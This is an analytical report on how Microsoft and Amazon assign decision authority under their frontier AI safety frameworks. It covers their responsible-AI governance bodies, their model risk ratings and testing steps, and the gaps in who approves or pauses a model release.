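# Who decides on frontier AI risk at Microsoft and Amazon: safety frameworks inside existing responsible-AI governance

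## Frontier safety frameworks and the question of who decides

Microsoft and Amazon build their own large AI models and sell other companies' models through their cloud services. In February 2025 each company published a policy on how it will test its most capable models for the ability to cause very serious harm, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon, and how it will act on the results. Microsoft's policy is the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company revised in February 2026. Amazon's is the Frontier Model Safety Framework.

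Amazon's policy commits the company not to deploy a model that exceeds its risk thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) commits the company to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

To keep these promises, a particular person or group has to refuse to release a model that fails its tests, probably against the wishes of colleagues who spent a year building it. Neither policy identifies who that would be. Microsoft leaves the final decision to "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" without naming them. At Amazon, "senior leadership", which the company does not define, approves the safeguards and takes part in the go/no-go decision. Both companies assigned the decision to existing executives and an existing AI governance programme, and neither created a post or committee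 for it.

### Frontier models and severe risks

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023) defined a frontier model as one that can do a wide variety of tasks and matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. Governments have mostly followed this definition since. In 2023 it chiefly covered the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Because the definition is relative, a model can drop out of the category as newer ones surpass it.

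The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) instead defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The two definitions usually cover the same models, but not always, because a model some way behind the leaders might still have dangerous capabilities in chemistry. Someone therefore has to judge whether a given model belongs under a company's policy before any testing starts.

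"Severe risk" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. In May 2024, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for such risks, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave help with building biological and chemical weapons as its example. The fullest account is *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both Microsoft and Amazon belong. It lists four features of the risks that call for special treatment. The model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines already do. The harm would include severe injury to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. There is a credible route from the model to the harm, even if an unlikely one. The harm could happen quickly or be impossible to reverse.

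Both companies test their models for risks involving weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Microsoft's 2026 revision added loss of human control over a model and large-scale manipulation of people. The company is still working out how to test for those two risks and what level of risk to accept.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and for acting on the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that specialises in evaluating AI models, proposed it and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, adopted the first one. (METR is not a complete outsider here: Amazon thanks it for feedback on the company's framework.)

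Amazon's rule on weapons shows the usual sequence. The company sets a Critical Capability Threshold in advance, which a model crosses if its instruction would let a non-specialist reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond what that person could manage with public research or existing tools. Testers then try to find the limit of what the model can do. If it crosses the threshold, engineers add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and testers check whether the safeguards hold. Amazon may release the model only if they do. Microsoft uses four ratings (low, medium, high and critical) instead of a single threshold, and must bring a high or critical rating down to medium or low before releasing the model.

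Some of this can be measured, such as how many virology questions a model answers correctly. But no test settles whether a safeguard is good enough, and two careful people could look at the same results and disagree about the release. Amazon's staff have to judge whether the measures "appropriately mitigate" the risk, and Microsoft's approvers have to weigh a model's marginal benefits against the remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such estimates are more qualitative than those in nuclear engineering, where engineers can often work from historical failure rates.

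They could also disagree about what to compare a model with. Microsoft and Amazon both ask how much a model adds to what is already available, and Microsoft includes other developers' openly downloadable models in that baseline. As rivals release stronger models, the same model therefore looks less dangerous than it would have a year earlier. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice of baseline as unresolved. The alternative is to compare every model with the tools available at a fixed date, as OpenAI does for biological and chemical weapons, using 2021 as the baseline year. That keeps the standard steady, but it may hold back a cautious company while its competitors proceed.

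If a framework were a formula, it would hardly matter who applied it. With this much left to judgement, it matters a good deal.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Both frameworks go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to these on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. The companies undertook to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Microsoft writes that its framework "has its genesis" in these commitments, and Amazon describes its own as consistent with them.

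AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the text the UK government published. In paragraph IV the companies agree, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. In paragraph VI they agree to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry this out. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), describes this as a commitment to "accountable governance structures".

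The text contains nothing else on who decides. Paragraph VI does not require a company to create a new post or name anyone, so an unnamed group of executives with a defined duty probably meets the wording. But in paragraph VII the companies also promised public transparency about how they carry out the earlier paragraphs, including the one on roles. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercially sensitive information whose release would do disproportionate damage. The job title of the person who approves a release seems unlikely to fall under either exception, though a company could argue that it needs the freedom to reorganise without rewriting a public document.

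The commitments are voluntary, and companies have interpreted them loosely. Twenty companies have signed, including four that joined after Seoul, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories with no framework. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices and published no separate policy on severe risks. Microsoft and Amazon did write separate policies, but placed them inside their existing practices. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had hinted at this approach in the Seoul press release, where he presented the commitments as an addition to work the company had begun in 2016.

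### What a responsible-AI programme covers

The work Smith had in mind belongs to what companies call responsible AI. A responsible-AI programme is the set of rules, reviews and staff that govern all of a company's AI products. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* lists six principles behind its programme: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The company also runs a central oversight process before release. In *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft reports training thousands of engineers and product managers in subjects such as defending AI systems against hidden malicious instructions. Amazon has its own programme, organised around eight "dimensions" of responsible AI.

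Most of what such a programme handles is very different from a weapons question. For software that ranks job applicants, for example, reviewers would want to know whether it marks down women or older people, where the applicants' data goes, and whether an employer could misuse the rankings. The answers depend on the employer, the country and its laws. If the software turns out to be unfair, applicants are harmed, but the company can correct it and compensate them. Reviewers ask the same questions again for each new product.

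A frontier safety framework applies to a handful of models, and the worry for each is a single catastrophic use by a stranger. It makes little difference whether that person reaches the model through a chatbot or an office application. Nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, so the important decision comes before release. Reviewers also need different expertise, because knowing employment law and statistical bias doesn't help them judge whether a model would help a beginner grow a pathogen.

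The Frontier Model Forum describes frontier safety frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny on top of a company's ordinary AI risk management. Microsoft and Amazon both accept that the two differ in subject matter. Microsoft separates the severe risks in its framework from the "more culturally contextual risks" that its broader programme handles, and Amazon calls its framework a complement to its wider responsible-AI work. Both companies nevertheless connect the two through governance. Amazon states that its framework will become part of an Amazon-wide Responsible AI Governance Program, and Microsoft's Executive Officers are by definition the people responsible for its general AI governance programme.

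### Five jobs in a release decision

"Who decides?" sounds like one question, but a release decision involves at least five jobs, and different people may hold them.

1. Someone triggers the review, by judging that a new or updated model belongs under the framework.
2. Someone tests the model and records the results.
3. Someone turns the results into a recommendation to release the model, to add safeguards first, or to hold it back.
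4. Someone approves or refuses the release. This power is the decision authority.
5. Someone checks afterwards whether the others did their work and whether the safeguards hold up in use.

Decision authority is easily confused with information and influence. An executive may receive a report of a worrying test result or be asked for advice, but has decision authority only if the launch stops when they say no. Words such as "review" or "oversight" in a policy do not show whether an executive has that power. Having one team hold several roles is not a problem in itself. Testers often make good recommenders because they know how far to trust their own results.

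Problems start when roles are unclear. Suppose a company gives its heads of research and security joint authority to approve models, with no rule for settling disagreements. The head of research approves a new model on Monday. The head of security takes longer to review the same test results and refuses on Wednesday. By then, the launch team has released the model based on the first approval, even though both executives followed the policy.

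Or suppose the policy requires a new review after any "major update", and engineers give an old model the ability to run code and browse the web. The engineers assume that the testers decide what counts as major, while the testers assume that the engineers will tell them. Nobody is responsible for triggering the review, so it never happens. An investigator a year later would find no decision to examine and nobody who clearly broke a rule.

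A conflict of interest is hardest to spot from outside when one vice president runs the model team, is responsible for the launch date and holds the decision authority. If a test result is borderline and she concludes that the safeguards are adequate, she may well be right, but nobody else can tell whether the evidence or the launch date persuaded her, and she may not be sure herself. Companies can reduce this problem by having somebody with no stake in the product give the approval, or by giving a second person a veto. Anthropic has tried to put such a person inside the company by creating a dedicated role, the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose holder is responsible for reducing catastrophic risk.

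### What outsiders can see

People outside Microsoft and Amazon who want to know who holds each job have to rely mostly on published policies and the companies' own reports. In a typical example, Amazon writes in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies describe their AI risk practices, that it uses its frontier framework to classify the risks of its Nova models. This is useful as a statement of policy, but it is self-reported.

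Such documents may omit releases that executives quietly refused and arguments that the security team lost. A company can publish a vague policy despite having a precise internal chart of who approves what, and it can ignore a precise policy. When a framework doesn't name who decides, employees may still know, but outsiders cannot hold that person to the promise or notice if the authority moves to someone with more interest in a launch.

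Other developers' frameworks are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and concluded that the commitments were often too loose for a reader to predict what a company would do or to determine later whether it had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median score.

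The public record is more informative about models that were released than about those that were not. Amazon has committed to publishing information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model, and Microsoft has committed to publishing a model's risk classification and the relevant evaluations. Anyone can check whether those documents exist for a given launch and whether they mention who approved it.

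## Microsoft's existing AI governance bodies and their powers

Microsoft defines its unnamed Executive Officers by their responsibility for its AI governance programme, so looking at who runs the programme may show who they are. Microsoft has described the programme at length in yearly transparency reports and customer training material. These are fairly clear about who writes the rules and who gives advice, but much less clear about who can stop a launch.

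### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) is an advisory committee. Natasha Crampton, now the Chief Responsible AI Officer, was its lead counsel before she set up the Office of Responsible AI, according to UN Global Compact's speaker biography, *Natasha Crampton*. Aether probably predates 2019, the year she started her current post according to ITU's biography, also titled *Natasha Crampton*.

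Microsoft training material that was online in June 2024 described Aether as an adviser to senior leaders, the Office and teams across the company. Its six working groups wrote guidance and tools for engineers, and their findings informed decisions to decline or limit sensitive uses of AI. Aether seems less prominent now. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists it among the teams that help find and reduce risks, alongside Microsoft Research and the AI Red Team, which attacks Microsoft's own systems to find weaknesses. The 2026 edition omits it from the description of the governance community. Aether may have a smaller role, or Microsoft may simply have shortened the description.

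The Office of Responsible AI, which Crampton leads, does the programme's central work. It advises teams on the law, organises training and runs the review of sensitive cases. Its clearest power is to choose which new policies to write and lead the drafting, in consultation with researchers, engineers and lawyers. A separate engineering team turns each policy into tools and technical instructions. Under the frontier framework, Crampton must also review changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them, but this duty does not cover the release of particular models.

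The Office would be more independent if it answered directly to the board, because an executive with a product to ship could not simply overrule it. Microsoft's own pages are hard to reconcile on whether it does. *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's internal AI projects, states that the Office "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". However, a diagram in Microsoft's 2025 transparency report lists the board first, then executive leadership, and then the Office. This makes a direct reporting line doubtful, and "reports into" may just mean that the Office sends the board reports.

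Microsoft also does not appear to have made public whom Crampton reports to. She signed the foreword to the 2025 report with Teresa Hutson, whom Microsoft then listed as corporate vice president of its Trusted Technology Group. The shared foreword doesn't establish that the Office sat in Hutson's group, and Crampton signed the 2026 foreword alone. Her manager probably has a say over her budget, and if that manager is also responsible for product launches, the Office could end up judging its own manager's products.

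### The Responsible AI Council and the people under it

Senior executives discuss this work in the Responsible AI Council, which meets every quarter. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, lead the Council, and its other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the business functions. Smith and Scott already oversaw it in May 2023, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Ramping Up Its 'Responsible AI Program'* (2023).

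Microsoft says these meetings provide "executive-level oversight" of its progress on its commitments, and it lists the Council's contributions as leadership, strategic guidance and executive support. None of these is a power to approve or refuse a release. The Council probably doesn't approve ordinary products either, because it meets only about every three months. In the year to June 2026, product teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review, or about ten every working day. The Council could in principle decide on the handful of frontier models, but a model ready the week after a meeting would wait almost three months unless the members held a special session.

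The corporate vice presidents have a firmer role as individuals. Microsoft calls them "accountable executives" who oversee how well their own part of the company follows the responsible-AI policies. If a division ignores a rule, there is at least a particular person to ask about it, but that person comes from the same division and would often have a stake in its products.

Each of these executives has a Division Lead, who runs the process day-to-day and keeps the executive informed. Below the Division Leads are the Responsible AI Champs, a network Microsoft started in 2020. According to the 2024 training material, managers in engineering and sales nominate the Champs, who do this work on top of their full-time jobs. Microsoft wanted the Champs to inform decision-makers rather than police them. They answer colleagues' questions, help with the paperwork and review impact assessments. A Champ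 who thinks a product is dangerous can escalate the case, but nothing in the description lets a Champ block the product.

The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee receives regular updates from Microsoft's responsible-AI leaders and gives guidance in return.

### Who had the last word

Only one group in the programme has ever been explicitly and publicly described as the final decision-maker. Microsoft's June 2024 training material gave that role to the Senior Leadership Team, the company's top executives, for "the most sensitive, novel, and significant AI development and deployment matters". The material did not name these executives, who also set the company's AI principles.

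It is doubtful whether this still holds. Microsoft's undated training unit *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, which was still online in June 2026, repeats the claim that the Senior Leadership Team decides "novel, high-impact cases" that reach it through Aether. The newer transparency reports do not describe that route, so the unit is probably old and unrevised.

In 2025, Microsoft wrote that leadership support for the programme started with Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and the Responsible AI Council. In 2026, it wrote that senior leadership "supported" the programme, partly through the Council's quarterly meetings. Neither year's account of governance and release reviews described the Senior Leadership Team as having the final decision on anything.

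Microsoft no longer promises, in its main public reports, that the hardest cases go to its most senior people, though they can overrule those below them regardless. The Senior Leadership Team may well overlap with the frontier framework's Executive Officers, but Microsoft has not publicly said that they are the same people.

### How a Sensitive Uses review works

The programme's most developed procedure for difficult cases is the Sensitive Uses review. A team has to submit an AI system for this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

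- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, as with software that decides who gets healthcare first
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alert systems in factories
- restrict or undermine people's human rights, as with camera systems that could discourage people from gathering in public.

Microsoft's training unit describes how the older version of the process handled one case. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses through a central online tool, which sent them to the local Responsible AI Champ. The Champ worked with the Office and the sales team to gather the facts, assess the effects on people, and look for similar past cases.

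A case went further only if there was no precedent or it needed more expertise. These three cases went to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group. The group rejected the use in traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough to prevent harm when it made mistakes, and the customer dropped the idea after Microsoft explained the problem. For the two prison uses, Microsoft agreed to help build a trial version. It asked for human control and staff training, and the customer had to come back to Microsoft before using the technology for anything else.

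Officially, the working group could only make recommendations, but by Microsoft's own account it "took separate decisions" on the three uses and determined that Microsoft would not support the first. This is the only case Microsoft describes from beginning to end, and the account does not mention any involvement by the Senior Leadership Team.

The current review process seems to start earlier. Microsoft says engineers register every new AI system in an internal tool during design, and their answers determine which reviews it needs. Before launch they complete a longer release assessment. Experts from the Office, the security and privacy teams and elsewhere then review any sensitive use and anything that involves generative AI. One advantage over the older process is that review no longer depends on an employee noticing that a case is sensitive. It does depend on engineers answering accurately,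 and over the past year Microsoft added quality checks on how teams classify their products.

The Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, within the Office's programme, now sets requirements for the uses it reviews, and these often go beyond the company's standard rules. When the team reviewed Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of radiology reports, its requirements led the developers to leave the feature off by default. The developers also prevented drafts from entering a patient's record until a radiologist had signed them off.

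Microsoft writes that a project is ready to go live once it clears all of its requirements and reviews, which implies that requirements are stronger than advice and that a project that fails them has to wait. Projects that fall under Microsoft's Restricted Uses cannot go ahead at all, so they need no case-by-case decision. In 2024 and early 2025, Microsoft added uses that the EU's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring, to this category. For other projects, Microsoft has not explained who decides if a product team thinks a requirement is unreasonable and wants to launch anyway.

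Microsoft handled more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30 per cent involved AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30 per cent were systems built for a particular customer. The broader review of generative AI products also grew, from just over 1,300 cases in 2024 to nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. These figures count submissions, and Microsoft does not give the number of refusals alongside them, so they don't show how often reviewers reject a case.

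### Where severe risks fit

Microsoft did not write its three Sensitive Uses criteria with weapons or loss of control over a model in mind. Its examples are about patients, factory workers and people in public places. Read literally, the second criterion would cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent, since that misuse causes physical injury. Loss of control does not fit as easily.

Reviewers seem willing to stretch the three criteria for Sensitive Uses review. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars in Microsoft's office software, went through review because it can act for the user, though it is not obvious which criterion it meets. In 2024 the team also reviewed AI for scientific research, usually developing a detailed threat model (an analysis of how someone might misuse the technology) and building safeguards from it. A frontier model could probably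 enter the process easily.

A bigger difficulty is that the reviewers may lack the expertise to judge a weapons risk. Microsoft lists the team's backgrounds as engineering, cybersecurity, product management, public policy, international relations, user research, data science, social science and law. A panel of colleagues adds expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security. Cybersecurity is well covered, but neither list includes biology or chemistry. The 1,900 earlier cases, many of them about healthcare or office software, would not offer much precedent either. Microsoft seeks this expertise outside the company. In the past year it worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in high-severity risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but it describes their work as evaluation, not approval.

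In 2025 the Office launched an Emerging Technologies programme to deal with risks that its formal rules do not yet cover. Microsoft describes the programme's subject as "frontier AI capabilities", but its examples are systems that remember earlier conversations and agents that operate a computer. A model could have these features without being close to the most capable of its day. Computer-operating agents do have some bearing on loss of control, because Microsoft writes that such abilities can make it harder to keep effective control of a system. The programme gives engineers early guidance that they can use before a formal policy exists. The Sensitive Uses team had already drafted guidance of this kind in 2024, on audio systems, image editing and agents.

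### The rebuilt Responsible AI Standard

Severe risks come under Microsoft's general responsible-AI programme most directly through the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rulebook for teams building AI products. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019 and published a revised one in 2022. It then supplemented the standard with requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on memory, agents and other new features in 2024 and 2025.

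In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft rebuilt the Standard, with contributions from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams. It now has one chapter for AI that Microsoft develops and another for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses. The first chapter separates models, the platform services customers build on, and finished applications. Each has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its abilities or uses call for extra checks.

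Scenario requirements apply only in particular situations, such as frontier models, agents or sensitive conversations. A companion chatbot, for example, would have to meet the core requirements for applications and a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, which requires developers to limit human-like behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement. A very capable new model would have to meet both the core requirements for models and the frontier requirements. The main benefit for Microsoft is that it can revise one scenario when the technology or the law changes, without changing the other requirements. The company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws during the rebuild, so it presumably expects to make such revisions often.

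The Frontier Governance Framework is still a separate policy, but Microsoft designed the frontier scenario so that a team following the Standard would arrive at the same expectations. Engineers can therefore work from one set of rules. As an example of the scenario approach, Microsoft says it applies some of its strictest measures to systems with the most significant cyber capabilities.

Some staff work on both frontier risks and other AI risks. University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026) profiles Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, who helps set baseline security requirements for teams that build AI. She also works on what she calls "frontier risks", including biological and chemical weapons, cyber warfare and the manipulation of people's beliefs. However, the scenario requirements that Microsoft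 has described cover how teams should identify, measure and reduce a frontier model's risks, while approval falls under the Frontier Governance Framework.

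## How Microsoft's framework reaches a deployment decision

Microsoft's fifteen-page Frontier Governance Framework covers approval on one page. Most of the rest describes the tests and safeguards that come before approval. Those earlier steps affect who decides, because a model can leave the process at several points without the executives seeing it.

### Which models come under the framework

Under the February 2026 text, Microsoft screens every model covered by the frontier-model laws of the European Union, California or New York. Microsoft does not say who determines whether a model is covered, but the Office of Responsible AI seems most likely, since it advises teams on the law.

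Microsoft also screens some models that it has fine-tuned, meaning that it trained an existing model, its own or another company's, further. The framework applies if the extra training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations), the limit is 10²⁵. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power another company's model took, it assumes 10²⁵ operations, which puts the limit at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. This assumption is cautious for the largest models. If the original really took 10²⁶ operations, the limit is a tenth of what it would be if Microsoft knew the true figure.

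Fine-tuning normally takes far less than a third of the computing power of the original training, so a team could teach another company's model a great deal about malware without coming near the limit. Microsoft partly closes this gap by repeating its closer tests after significant fine-tuning that might affect a dangerous capability, but only on models that have already been through those tests. An outside model that has never been through them would get only the ordinary checks of the responsible-AI programme.

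In 2025 the scope depended more on what engineers were trying to build. Microsoft screened any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or that it expected to have them, as well as any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to pre-train (the first and usually longest stage of training). The new legal test is harder for a team to argue its way around, but it may not cover a small model that engineers expect to be unusually capable, which the old wording clearly covered.

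### The first screen

The first test is the leading indicator assessment, which uses general benchmarks and doesn't ask about weapons at all. Microsoft measures six abilities that it regards as precursors of dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long documents
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering.

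A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70 per cent on it, since a test that every leading model passes can't show which one is ahead. It must also measure an advanced general ability, rather than an application such as predicting financial markets, and contain enough questions to average out the randomness in a model's answers. Microsoft wants to replace these benchmarks with more direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those improve.

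Microsoft runs the screen during pre-training, after pre-training, after post-training (which turns a raw model into a usable assistant) and before deployment, then repeats it at least every six months. The early runs let Microsoft pause and add safeguards while a model is still in training, but the framework does not assign anyone to order a pause.

A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to closer testing. In 2025 Microsoft defined this phrase in a footnote as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or better than frontier performance in most of them. The 2026 text keeps the phrase but omits the definition, and the change log does not list this change.

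The missing definition matters most for a model that is slightly worse than its best rivals at everything. Under the 2025 footnote, the framework's process would have ended here for such a model, even though it might have extensive knowledge of chemistry. Now one reviewer could send it on for further assessment because it is close to the frontier, while another could end the process because it has not reached the frontier. Microsoft doesn't say who makes this decision.

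### The deeper assessment and the four ratings

In the deeper capability assessment, testers look for the dangerous capabilities themselves. Microsoft requires them to record their assumptions, methods and results, and any doubts about whether the method works. They must also try to draw out everything the model can do. For a cyber test, they might train the model further on hacking exercises, connect it to the tools a hacker would use, or set several copies to work together. They must then allow for what a real attacker with more money or time could achieve.

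The assessment also covers conditions outside the model. Testers may consider the safeguards in the product around it, the institutions that would hinder an attacker, and how much the model adds beyond the tools people can already get.

The framework does not specify who does the testing. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), part of the same OECD scheme that Amazon reports to, the company's AI Red Team works independently of product teams and manually attacks models designated high-risk. The developers of other models generally do this testing themselves, and a launch review checks their work. The AI Red Team therefore probably does much of the deeper assessment.

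Microsoft does assign one decision, whether to bring in outside testers, to internal experts who are independent of the model's developers. Apart from internal audit, this is the only job for which the framework requires independence.

The results lead to a rating on each tracked risk. Microsoft left the definitions unchanged between the two versions:

| Rating | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomy |
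|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not answer, or gives only public information | Helps gather public information but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks, such as software tasks that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives some help to a PhD-level expert with a known threat | Helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing or spoofing by automating parts of the planning | Does software tasks worth a few hours of human work but needs people to correct complex errors |
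| High | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to someone with a general science education with a known one | Gives meaningful help to a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks | Does a range of tasks worth several days of human work and corrects complex errors, or does the vast majority of coding at expert level |
| Critical | Gives meaningful help to an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person | Gives meaningful help to a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major weaknesses, or lets well-resourced experts defeat hardened targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the labour cost |

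The ratings depend heavily on how "meaningful" is interpreted, and there are gaps between them. For example, a model that helps a moderately skilled criminal with a moderately damaging attack fits neither the medium nor the high rating for cyberattacks. Microsoft does not identify who chooses the rating.

Microsoft's framework has no ratings yet for loss of control or harmful manipulation. A team can test a model for either risk, but nobody can give it a high rating and trigger the requirements that come with one.

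### Safeguards and re-testing

Every model that goes through the first screen gets basic security protection. Models rated high get stronger measures that should stop most cybercrime groups and dishonest insiders from stealing them. Microsoft restricts who can access the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), encrypts them, and has security testers, sometimes from outside the company, try to steal them. For models rated critical, Microsoft says security practices need more work, and it expects to use hardened workstations and limit how fast data can leave the network.

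The developers also add safeguards against misuse. They can monitor customers for abuse, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or release it first to a small group of trusted users. Testers then assess the model again, and it needs a rating of low or medium to go ahead. If it doesn't get one, the developers add more safeguards.

This second rating is harder to interpret than the first. Microsoft describes re-rating the model's "capabilities", but refusals and monitoring leave most capabilities intact and only make them harder to access. A thief with a copy of the weights could remove the refusals. Microsoft also uses the term "safety buffer" in this passage's heading without explaining it. It may mean that medium, the highest acceptable rating, is below the level that causes serious concern.

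The framework does not assign the re-test to anyone, so it could be done by the first testers or by the people who built the safeguards, who would be checking their own work. It also does not specify who would declare that no safeguard is good enough, which is the condition for pausing development and deployment. The Executive Officers have power only over deployment, and the 2026 text gives nobody the authority to stop a training run if a dangerous result turns up halfway through.

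### The recommendation and the final decision

Once testing is complete, the Executive Officers or their delegates receive the results from before and after the safeguards, together with a recommendation for deployment. Microsoft requires the recommendation to argue three points:

1. The safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk.
2. The model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk.
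3. The safeguards and documentation will allow a secure and trustworthy deployment.

The framework doesn't specify who must write this. If the model's developers write it, they would be making the case for their own product. The Office of Responsible AI could probably write a more detached version.

The recommendation can only be in favor of release. The framework has no equivalent document for a team that opposes release, and nobody has to set out the objections. The executives receive the test results, but they might have to notice a worrying finding themselves in a long technical file. Requiring the testers to write a page on the strongest reasons to refuse would add very little work.

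The Executive Officers or their delegates then make "the final decision" on whether to approve the recommendation. Microsoft describes this authority in firmer terms than it uses for the Responsible AI Council. They must also judge whether the recommendation came from a good-faith attempt to find the model's full capabilities and reduce its risks. Microsoft doesn't describe what happens after a refusal, but presumably the developers go back to adding safeguards.

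### Who the Executive Officers might be

Microsoft capitalises "Executive Officers" like a defined term, but neither version of the framework defines it. The framework describes them only as "responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program", which fits at least three groups of people.

They might be the two leaders of the Responsible AI Council, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, which would explain the plural. But the framework does not mention the Council, and overseeing a programme at quarterly meetings may not be the same as being responsible for it.

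Alternatively, Microsoft may be using the term as it does in its securities filings, which name the company's executive officers. As of 30 July 2025, Microsoft listed seven: Satya Nadella (the chief executive), Smith, and the heads of finance, sales, marketing, human resources, and strategy. The list did not include Scott or Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, though it may have changed since. If Microsoft means the term in this sense, Scott could approve a model only as a delegate, even though he co-leads the Council.

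Most of those seven have no visible responsibility for AI governance, so the rest of the phrase would narrow the group to Smith and perhaps Nadella. Both also have to care about sales. Microsoft warned investors in its 2026 annual report that its AI spending might not bring in the expected revenue. An executive who has to explain such a shortfall to shareholders would have a reason to find a model's benefits persuasive.

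The phrase could also describe the people who run the programme day to day, above all Crampton, whose Office manages Microsoft's responsible-AI governance and defines the roles within it. But the framework mentions the Chief Responsible AI Officer by title on the same page, where it assigns her to review changes to the document. If Microsoft had wanted her to approve releases, it could easily have used her title again. Another possibility is the corporate vice presidents whom Microsoft calls "accountable executives", but each is responsible for only one part of the company.

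Smith is the best guess for one of the Executive Officers, because he co-leads the Council and was on the 2025 securities list. The plural implies at least one more person, who could be Scott or Nadella, but the evidence doesn't favour one over the other.

### Who may be a delegate

Even if Microsoft published the executives' names, a delegate could still make the decision. The framework assigns each of the executives' duties to them "or their delegates", so someone else may receive the documents, give the final approval and judge whether the testing was done in good faith.

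Delegation is reasonable because an executive may be travelling when an urgent decision comes up, and a security specialist may understand a cyber evaluation much better than the company's president does. Large companies delegate most decisions, so it would be odd if the framework did not allow it for this one.

But Microsoft sets no limits on the delegation. The delegate doesn't have to hold a certain rank, know anything about weapons or cyberattacks, or work outside the division that built the model. The executive could delegate one decision or all of them indefinitely, and the framework doesn't require a written record. So the people who decide whether to hire an outside tester must be independent, but the person who approves the release doesn't have to be.

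Microsoft also has no published rule for disagreement. If one Executive Officer approves a model and another refuses, it is unclear from the framework whether approval has to be unanimous, whether the most senior person decides, or whether one signature is enough. It is also unclear whether a launch would stop while an executive tried to withdraw an approval that a delegate gave in their name.

### Models rated low or medium

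The framework's appendix lists deployment requirements beside the ratings. Microsoft allows deployment of low and medium models "in line with Responsible AI Program requirements", so they go through that programme's usual reviews. High and critical models need "further review and mitigations". Microsoft doesn't say who carries out the further review, or whether it goes beyond the re-testing and executive decision described earlier in the document.

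The framework does not make clear whether the executives see models rated low or medium risk. The appendix suggests they don't, because it describes the full release process for those models without mentioning executive approval. The first part of the recommendation also suggests this, because it assumes the model needed safeguards to reduce its risk to low or medium.

On the governance page, by contrast, Microsoft does not limit the final decision to high and critical models. Every model that goes through the deeper assessment gets a pre-safeguard rating, which the executives receive among other things. A medium model would meet the first requirement without further work, and somebody could still write the other two parts of the recommendation.

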